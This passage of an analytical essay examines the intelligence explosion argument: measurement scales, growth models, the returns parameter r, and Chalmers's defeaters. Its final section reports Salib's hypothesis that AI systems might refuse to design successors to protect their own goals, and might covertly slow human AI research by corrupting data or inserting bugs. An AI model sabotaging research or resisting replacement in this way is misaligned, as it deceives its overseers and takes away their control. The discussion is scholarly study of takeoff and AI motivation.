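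Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, and that their creators could make these safe enough to have nothing to fear. If the creators destroyed us anyway, that would be a defeater, which his conclusion already makes an exception for. This reply addresses the simulation argument but not the doubt about general intelligence. Chalmers had tried to avoid that doubt in 2010 with a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence.

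Psychologists have long disagreed about whether intelligence is a single general ability. As *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts, Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that people have one general factor of intelligence as well as abilities specific to particular tasks. In 1938, Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. Later psychologists, such as John Carroll in 1993, combined the two views by placing specific abilities under general ones.

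Even if Spearman was right, his factor describes the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. Other species needn't follow that pattern. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, gives the example of dogs, which read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, although people usually consider chimpanzees more intelligent. Chalmers accepts that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

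### The same machines on three scales

Suppose everyone agrees on which machines are more intelligent than which. That still doesn't settle how much more intelligent they are. Take four machines, each designed by the one before:

| Machine | Scale A | Logarithm of A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 0.875 |

On scale A, intelligence doubles with every machine. On the logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it rises by one point each time, and on the last scale it approaches 1 without reaching it. If each design takes a year and the series continues, after ten years intelligence will have risen a thousandfold on scale A and by ten points on the logarithmic scale, though the machines can do exactly the same things whichever scale is used.

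The proportionality thesis can be true on one scale and false on another. On scale A, the fourth machine is twice as intelligent as the third (8 against 4), and the best machine it can design is twice as intelligent as the best the third can design (16 against 8). On the logarithmic scale, the fourth machine scores 3 and the third scores 2, while their best designs score 4 and 3. The thesis fails on this scale because 50% more intelligence brings only 33% more design ability.

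A defender can also change the scale, rescoring the machines in the series that starts at 200, 220 and 231 and stays below 243 as 1, 2, 4 and so on. The machines keep the same order, but intelligence now doubles with each one forever, so the thesis holds throughout the series. It makes no sense to ask whether the thesis is true until someone fixes the scale.

Chess ratings show how the choice of scale can determine whether growth looks linear or exponential. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in the Elo ratings of chess programs, and he invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a measure that shows exponential gains instead. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Anywhere on the scale, a player with a lead of 400 rating points can expect to score ten times as many game points as the opponent. If a program gains 400 rating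 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its expected ratio of game points against a fixed opponent grows exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. It would be odd, though, to call that ratio a measure of intelligence.

### Can intuition choose the scale?

Chalmers raises the rescaling problem himself. He says that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough for "far greater than human" to mean what it seems to mean.

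This rules out the more artificial scales. If the machines in the series below 243 can soon do hardly anything their designers couldn't, nobody would call each of them twice as intelligent as the last. It also casts doubt on using hardware as a measure. Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which by that measure would make computers 33 million times more intelligent. He finds this implausible and asks anyone who believes it to explain what they mean by intelligence. If we used the logarithm of the transistor count, computers would be about three times as intelligent. That sounds less absurd, but it's hard to say why the logarithm would be the correct measure.

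Intuition is less useful for choosing between reasonable scales. Suppose a mouse scores 1, an average human 60 and the best human 100. On a logarithmic scale that counts doublings, these scores become 0, 5.9 and 6.6. Most people would say that mice are far below us and that humans are fairly close together. The logarithmic scale fits this judgement at least as well as the original scale does. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the mouse and the average human is eight times the gap between the average and the best human, compared with one and a half times on the original.

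AI++ starts at 199 on the original scale, but at about 13.3 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an original score of 10,000. Our intuitions about mice and people are consistent with either scale, and we have no intuitions about machines that would score between 199 and 10,000 on the original scale, because no one has encountered one.

Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. That is a good reply to Dennett, but it doesn't solve the rescaling problem, because we can stretch or compress a measure of something we care about as easily as any other.

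### Programming ability instead of intelligence

Chalmers gives a version of his argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. It uses a capacity G that amplifies itself and a capacity H that people care about. His example is programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H. His proof that G grows without limit does not cover H. For H to explode too, large enough increases in G have to bring increases in H, which Chalmers calls "loose tracking". G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H, there is a level of G above which every system of the relevant kind has more than that level of H.

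In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H, so there was no link between them to defend. It seemed obvious that vastly more intelligent machines would be vastly better at science, strategy and everything else people associate with intelligence. The new version makes this hidden premise explicit and requires a separate premise for each capacity we substitute for H. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, make weapons, bring about world peace and be happy, and thinks the case is stronger for science than for happiness.

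This removes the need for one general intelligence, but it doesn't remove the rescaling problem. The proof about G still relies on proportions, so someone has to define "10% better at programming". That may be easier than defining "10% more intelligent", because programs have measurable features, such as how long they take to run.

### When the link holds and when it fails

Let H be the ability to prove theorems, and suppose it rises with programming ability like this:

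H = 10 × log₁₀ G

People have a G of 100, so their H is 20. A system needs a G of 10,000 to reach an H of 40, and a G of 1,000,000 to reach an H of 60. For every level of H, some level of G is high enough to produce it, so the link holds and H grows without limit if G does.

Loose tracking may still be too weak to matter. If G rises by 10% per generation, H doubles in 49 generations, but a hundredfold rise in H takes 4,784. Loose tracking requires only that H eventually reach such levels, so an argument for a rapid explosion in H needs a stronger link between G and H.

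Let H be the ability to predict how a new drug will affect patients. Better programs get more out of the existing trial data, so the share of correct predictions rises from 40% to 50% and then towards 60%. Suppose the remaining cases depend on facts about the human body that nobody has recorded. Then no amount of programming ability takes a system above 60%, and the link from G to H fails. G can still explode, but each new machine is better than the last at writing programs that write programs and hardly any better at predicting the effects of drugs.

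Chalmers makes the link between G and H easier to defend in two ways. The link only has to hold for one type of system, as with the proportionality thesis. And G only has to correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. A machine that is very bad at proofs might write an excellent theorem prover, and a machine that isn't happy might be able to create happy ones.

The second suggestion helps when a machine lacks a skill that it could build into another machine. It doesn't help with the drugs, because the new machine would lack the data too. Someone would have to run more trials, which take time however good the programmer is.

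Chalmers made a similar substitution in 2012 in reply to critics who thought he had left out something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for example, stressed understanding. Chalmers answered that the argument still works if we equate intelligence with understanding. It does if systems that understand more can create systems that understand proportionately more, but that is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

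### Is G too vague to mean anything?

When Massimo Pigliucci and others in the audience asked about intelligence, Chalmers said that his argument depended only on a quantity G. Pigliucci objected that G was also undefined, because Chalmers did not specify the quantity, the abilities that went with it, or the mathematical relation between them. He also thought the argument extrapolated from the growth of computing power, and so should be about computing power rather than intelligence.

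Chalmers answers much of this in the published paper. He defines his three levels of AI and states exactly how G has to be related to H. He also says that hardware trends are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because he considers software the main bottleneck. He leaves G unspecified on purpose, like the n in a proof about all whole numbers, so the argument applies to any capacity that meets the conditions.

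Pigliucci still has a point, because a proof about every G that meets certain conditions applies to the world only if such a G exists. Chalmers offers programming ability as a candidate but doesn't test whether it meets the conditions. He says it is an open question how far different abilities correlate, but suspects that enough of them do for an explosion to be interesting.

### Uneven abilities in current AI

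Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people. They note that language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but AI systems still have trouble reliably interpreting everyday visual scenes. A person with the same test score would find the scenes easy, so the score is a much poorer guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's.

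The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied bear more directly on G and H. They did the engineering without help but tested their ideas badly, so if G is programming ability and H is the ability to do research, they had a lot of G and not much H.

This doesn't refute the link, which allows H to lag far behind G as long as H keeps rising. In Anthropic's tests, newer Claude models were better than older ones both at speeding up code and at choosing the next step in a research project. That is some evidence that the two abilities rise together, but they could also have risen because Anthropic trained the newer models for both. In that case, a machine that was better only at programming might be no better at research.

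## What makes a series of better machines an explosion?

If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, forty-nine machines are enough for a hundredfold rise in intelligence. This takes about four years at one machine a month, but almost five centuries at one every ten years. Nobody would call the slower series an explosion, yet Good's steps and Chalmers's induction fit both equally well, because neither specifies the time between machines.

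Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. Good never gives a figure for it, and Chalmers addresses it only through an assumption about faster hardware, separate from his proof. Growth models include time from the start, usually through an equation that links how fast the machines are improving to how good they already are.

People disagree about how fast the growth has to be. Thorstad points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. He says most authors mean something faster, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good's 1962 definition of "explosive" was much less demanding. He meant far faster than any previous scientific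 development, which a steady but very quick rise would satisfy.

### Solomonoff's shrinking design cycle

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model of this kind in 1985. As Ord retells it, the model starts from Moore's law and supposes that AI researchers, running on the computers that they improve, take over the work of keeping it going. Each doubling of computing speed then doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the total is

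2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling, which completes a thousandfold rise, comes less than two days before the end of the fourth year. Infinitely many more doublings follow in the remaining time.

Hans Moravec later found that the time per generation doesn't have to halve at each step for the total to stay finite. Suppose the first generation takes two years and the nth generation works n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. That sum has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed.

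Ord generalises this into a theorem. When machines improve in separate steps, their ability reaches infinity by some date if and only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. He calls the second condition the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose each machine adds the square of its own level, so that the levels run 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. At one machine a year, the level grows very fast but is still finite after any number of years. Machines that gain only one point each time, however, can reach infinity in a finite time if their generation times shrink quickly enough.

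Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that manages its prompts and tools, in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out soon if nothing else improves. Better ways of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades.

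If generation times stop shrinking and each step still brings the same percentage gain, growth settles into an exponential. Ord therefore sketches an explosion that begins at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work, continues at a constant and much higher percentage rate, and then levels off. The explosion could fizzle at any stage if the gains run out first.

Good's argument is only slightly weaker if growth never becomes infinite. Ord himself warns that even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

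The infinite version at least avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale for intelligence. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so the choice between those two scales makes no difference. It still matters whether the scale has an upper limit. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes at a certain kind of task. The average time between its failures can go to infinity while its success rate only reaches 100%, and the system may be no better at anything else.

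Solomonoff's halving also requires every doubling to take the same amount of research. But sustaining Moore's law has taken more and more researchers and money, so researchers who work twice as fast would need more than half the previous time for each doubling. Later models are meant to account for this.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it through an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942.

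A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases other neutrons, which can split more atoms. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released later than the rest, as fragments of the split atoms decayed, and the reaction would have died out without them. Yudkowsky says that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each neutron leads to the same number of new ones in both cases, but 14 doublings take 28 minutes in the first case and 1.4 seconds in the second.

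Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing that intelligence behaves like uranium. He uses the reactor to separate three positions on machine intelligence:

- **A factor below 1 gives a fizzle.** Many computing problems take exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. An AI that puts in an amount of work w then gains only about log w, and reinvesting this adds almost nothing. If w is a million, its natural logarithm is 13.8, and another 13.8 units of work raise that by about 0.00001.
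- **A factor slightly above 1 gives combustion.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with people reinvesting what they discover. AI gradually joins this process and speeds it up, but no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to Hanson, who predicted an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.
- **A factor far above 1, with quick reinvestment, gives an explosion.** People have never been able to spend the proceeds of science on bigger or faster brains for themselves. An AI could, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, and it wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

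The boundary between the last two depends on how one defines "explosion". An economy that doubled every month would grow about four thousandfold in a year, which is surely explosive by Good's 1962 definition.

Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for an explosion. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have required exponentially more evolution. He admits this is "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is still relevant because natural selection did not become more intelligent as the brains did. If a designer that never improves can keep making progress, one that improves with its products should progress faster. But this evidence comes only from brains up to the human level, and the argument is about what happens above it.

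### Bostrom's ratio and Benthall's objection

Nick Bostrom put the two sides of the question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes.

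Bostrom called the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Thorstad reports that Bostrom considers a moderate or fast takeoff highly likely. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

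If a system improves itself, its optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall (2015) objected in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system would probably make the easy improvements first. If optimization power and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio stays constant and intelligence grows only linearly.

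A machine that starts with an intelligence of 100 and at first gains 10 points a year reaches 10,000 after about 46 years if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine keeps gaining 10 points a year and takes 990 years. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, it takes 180 years. Bostrom's formula allows all three cases, so we can't tell from it which to expect.

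Benthall accepts that his objection is not decisive and tries to strengthen it by looking at one ability, prediction, which he treats as drawing conclusions from data by Bayesian inference. A machine can improve at this by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with better assumptions, or getting better data. But it can't be more accurate than a perfect calculation, and its hardware limits its speed. Its starting assumptions are by definition what it had before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way to change them. The only remaining way to improve is to get better data, which it has to collect from the world.

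This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become superintelligent just by thinking about its own code. It is a weaker reason to expect high recalcitrance early on, since Benthall doesn't estimate how far real machines are from perfect accuracy or from the speed their hardware allows. And a machine that designs a successor can give it starting assumptions based on everything it has learned.

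In support of low recalcitrance, Bostrom suggests, for example, that people could quickly improve the first emulated brain by simplifying the simulation, or improve an AI by letting it learn from something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long, and notes that Bostrom expects emulation to reach diminishing returns. *Superintelligence 6* describes the stocks of unused hardware and text as one-off gains that developers have probably used up already. Without such gains, Bostrom's argument for speed has to rely on an enormous rise in optimization power.

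### The returns parameter r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, rises faster than the effort available to overcome it. They imagine AI that can do every task in AI research but runs on a fixed stock of computers, so all further progress comes from software.

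One toy model starts with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the efficiency of AI software, so the same computers can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two AIs need three months to write the 6 papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though more AIs are working on it.

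Now suppose the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Each is still harder than the last, but they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, because the number of AIs doubles each time while the work rises by only half. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Doublings speed up only when each takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

Eth and Davidson define the returns parameter r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If R is all the research done so far and S is the level of software, both starting at 1, the times follow in four steps:

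1. By the definition of r, S = R^r.
2. The software does the research on fixed hardware, so research accumulates at a rate equal to S. This means dR/dt = R^r.
3. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). That is 4 at r = 0.5, 2 at r = 1, and about 1.41 at r = 2.
4. The time it takes R to grow from a to b is the integral of R^(−r) from a to b.

At r = 0.5, the integral is 2√b − 2√a. The first doubling raises R from 1 to 4 and takes 2 units of time. The second raises R from 4 to 16 and takes 4 units, and the third takes 8. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The last column of the table converts these times to calendar time, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

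| r | First three doublings, in model units | Time for a thousandfold rise if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 8 | about 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.15, 1.55, 2.09 | about 4.5 years |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.29, 0.21, 0.15 | 3.3 months |

At r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into one unit of time. At r = 0.5, software improves by the same amount in every unit of time, which is the linear growth Benthall described.

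Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in an equation for how the growth of A depends on its level:

rate of growth = kA^r

In the model above, that exponent is 2 − 1/r, with r as Eth and Davidson define it. The exponent equals r only when both are 1, and a value above 1 for either means that growth accelerates.

The table also shows that software can improve substantially even when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this may be close to the current yearly rate of AI progress from all sources, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

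### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of trial-and-error learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

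These figures leave out some gains, such as better ways of using a model after its training and abilities that earlier models lacked. Eth and Davidson think each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, and so put its current value at about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing during past software progress but doesn't grow in their scenario.

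Their range includes both a thousandfold rise that takes most of a century and one that takes a few months. They conclude that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it, but say nobody can be confident either way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* blames the disagreement among experts on empirical work that has used flawed data and models.

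Training time could also slow the process. If every new model takes months to train, a cycle of improvement can't be completed in days, whatever the value of r. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they can make it three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten for a larger model. Training time would then delay an explosion without preventing it. Generation times wouldn't fall to zero, but a thousandfold rise doesn't require that.

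The parameter measures how much research a fixed number of computers can do, not intelligence as Good understood it. If software efficiency rises a thousandfold, people can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI that is no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower limit on what could happen, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. But he adds that researchers still have to model an actual intelligence explosion.

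### Do harder ideas rule out acceleration?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect such growth, and says they must give "many excellent reasons" to believe in it, not just a few suggestive considerations.

His main argument against the growth is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish near the surface bite easily and are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money.

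Thorstad expects AIs that do research to face the same difficulty. They may keep track of existing knowledge better than people do, but they would be searching for the same remaining ideas.

Ideas probably do get harder to find, and r already accounts for this. In the version of the toy model that speeds up, each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

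The chip example fits the reply better than the objection. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about 3 million, which is between 21 and 22 doublings. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up this pace took about eighteen times as much research effort, or just over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates by Davidson, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, but warn that these may be too high. If the chips had been able to do the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far more than eighteen-fold. But chips in 2014 couldn't do it, so people had to supply the extra effort.

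So diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if they are steep enough to push r below 1. Present estimates don't settle whether they are, so they fall short of the strong support that Thorstad asks for. But they seem to offer more than a few suggestive considerations, since most of Epoch's central estimates are above 1. The acceleration would last only as long as r stayed above 1. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, but they see no reason to expect those limits just above the first AI that can automate research.

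Thorstad's other argument about growth is harder to answer. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used rose exponentially, but performance rose only linearly. The logarithmic scale of chess ratings explains some of the linear rise in games, but it doesn't obviously explain the results for weather or oil.

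A labour explosion can go ahead regardless, because it requires more AI researchers, not better ones. But suppose the best machine starts with an intelligence of 100 and each doubling of software adds only 5 points. Twenty doublings bring it to 200, which takes less than two years at one doubling a month. That is enough for AI++ if we measure the gap between humans and mice in points. If we measure the gap as a ratio, the machine has to reach 10,000, which takes 1,980 doublings. Software would then have to become more efficient by a factor with nearly 600 digits, which is not believable for any value of r.

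The returns parameter, r, can resolve the objection about ideas but not the one about linear performance. An explosion of research labour leads to an explosion of intelligence only if ability rises quickly enough with the research or computing behind it, and r doesn't measure how quickly ability rises.

### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or something blocks the feedback loop. They model how the pace of algorithmic progress changes when algorithms become 1% more efficient, with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant. If the pace rises by less than 1%, growth slows and fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates on its own.

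They rearrange this condition into a product of three factors, each of which someone could measure:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first factor, the return to research, is essentially the r of the simpler model. The second is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the third is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Using r alone means assuming that the other two factors multiply to 1. That is reasonable if AI does all the research and efficiency translates directly into more AI researchers. While people still do much of the work, the product of those two factors may be lower. If r is 1.4 but the other two multiply to 0.5, the product of all three is 0.7 and progress slows instead of accelerating.

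Even the first factor is hard to estimate. On a path of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to 10-fold a year, for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples each year, roughly in line with their figures for staff and chips, the lowest estimate gives a return of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1.

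For a rough test of the whole loop, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From AI engineers' reports of how much the tools help them, they estimate that each point has added around 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. If the percentages compound, a model ten points higher makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with the roughly 4 times needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

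On this estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of their own productivity are weak evidence, however. Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also say the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

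If an intelligence explosion does begin, it may be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, the total only halves. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

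The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and computers can often check such work by running the new program and timing it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish this narrow ability from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ability can accelerate while the broad ones do not. Mathematics and much of programming might also speed up, because their results are easy to check too. But Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, including those where answers can't be checked quickly.

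## Would a machine that could design a better one get it built?

### The machine that refused

Good argued that because an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines," an intelligence explosion "would then" follow. He noticed that this could fail if a machine refused to design a better one, as in a science-fiction story he recalled where the machine doesn't want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be selfish, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

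This answers the concern of a machine whose only objection is to being replaced, but it gives a machine with no interest in improvement no reason to start. A machine that cares about its present goals may also object to drastic change as much as to replacement, since the result may no longer pursue those goals. The machine also has to build the new equipment, buy it or persuade someone to supply it, and being able to design it doesn't mean it can do any of these.

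### Does "absent defeaters" empty the conclusion?

Chalmers starts from the principle that anyone able to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Two kinds of defeater can therefore stop a capable agent from acting. A motivational defeater is a lack of will, as when people or machines decide not to create a successor, and a situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster. He thinks the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion are more likely to involve motivation than ability.

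Chalmers doesn't try to prove that defeaters won't occur, and he doesn't think facts about AI alone could rule them out. Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that perhaps they would, and that he was satisfied with the limited conclusion that there will be an explosion if there are no defeaters.

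A small risk at each step could still make the whole series unlikely. With gains of 10% per machine, 48 more machines must follow the first AI+ to complete a hundredfold rise. If each had an independent 2% chance of never being built, the series would have only a 38% chance of getting that far. The calculation is too pessimistic if several groups are building machines, because another group can continue when one stops.

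A defeater has to stop a system from using an ability it has. This test works for wars and changes of mind, but Chalmers admits resource limits are hard to classify. A shortage might stop a machine from using its ability to create a better one, or it might mean the machine never had the ability. In 2010, he said the difference wouldn't matter much for his purposes. In 2012, he listed resource limits as situational defeaters.

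Whether lack of money counts as a defeater matters more than Chalmers suggests. Suppose the first AI+ costs $100 million, and each better machine costs ten times as much as the one before. The seventh then costs $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. If lack of money is a defeater, Chalmers's conclusion can still be true, because there would be AI++ if someone could pay for it. But nobody could, even if the world were at peace and everyone wanted it built. If we say instead that a machine can't create what nobody can afford, the proportionality thesis and the amplification premise both fail after a few steps.

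The same machines exist on either reading, but on the first, the conclusion holds only because it makes an exception for the resources that progress ordinarily requires.

Chalmers's own principle suggests that it would be better to count only unusual shortages as defeaters. A company's bankruptcy would count because it is an unfavourable circumstance, but a price above the output of the whole world would not, since it isn't a matter of circumstances. The conclusion would then be some guide to what to expect, but a defender would have to show that each machine in the series is affordable.

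### Would a machine want a more intelligent successor?

The usual view is that a machine able to improve itself would do so. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard reason, which is that making yourself smarter probably helps you achieve whatever you want.

The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in 2023) that most machines able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. He writes of machines "fearing" their successors as shorthand for how a machine that pursues goals would act, so his argument doesn't require machines to have feelings.

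Many people worry that a machine far more capable than humans, with different goals, would take the resources humans need or get rid of humans altogether. Salib argues that a more capable successor would, for the same reasons, endanger the machine that built it. In his example, a machine that makes paper clips builds a more powerful machine to collect steel, and the new machine begins taking apart its maker's hardware.

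The obvious precaution is to give the successor the same goal, but Salib sees two difficulties:

- The goal may refer to the machine that has it. If the first machine gets credit only for paper clips that it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal gets credit only for its own. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is better at competing.
- Training doesn't reliably produce the goal that it rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

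A machine that picked up its goals through training couldn't easily copy them into a successor, because they would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The machine could retrain itself instead of building a successor, but that could change its goals too.

Salib expects machines to recognise this danger before they can do advanced AI research, and to learn how to pass on their goals reliably only after they can do that research. He points out that most people can follow the argument about dangerous machines, few can improve AI, and nobody has found a way to guarantee a machine's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human level, at least if the machines get to decide.

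If Salib is right, most AI+ systems will have a built-in motivational defeater. This would not refute Chalmers's argument, which already makes an exception for defeaters, but its conclusion would rarely apply.

One reply is that a machine can choose improvements that don't change its goals. Good's new equipment is an example, since the same program on faster chips has the same goals. Salib accepts that this kind of improvement is less risky, but he adds that the machine might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster might lead to new goals. Exact copies also start with the same goals, though Salib warns that they would become rivals if each copy's goals were about itself. Since speed and copying are the main advantages in Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for rapid progress, a machine could improve a great deal before it had to risk retraining.

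Refusing has risks too. As Salib notes, people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A machine that won't design its successor may therefore be replaced by one that people designed, whose goals it had no chance to influence. Designing the successor itself could be safer, even without a guarantee. Salib suggests machines might also cooperate to delay human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. This would be much harder than declining a task, and people would be trying to prevent it.

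The strongest reply on Good's behalf is that people can ask a machine for a better design and build it themselves, so his argument doesn't need a machine that wants a successor. Salib allows that people may push AI beyond the human level without any self-improving machine, and may use systems with no awareness of their own goals to do the research. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, Claude models sped up the training of other AI models because researchers gave them the task.

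So at first, people's motives matter most. A decision to stop is a motivational defeater if everyone makes it, but a company that stops alone ends only its own series of machines. Salib observes that leading American firms defend going ahead by saying Chinese competitors would continue without them. He doubts that countries could enforce an agreement to stop.

### From a design to a working machine

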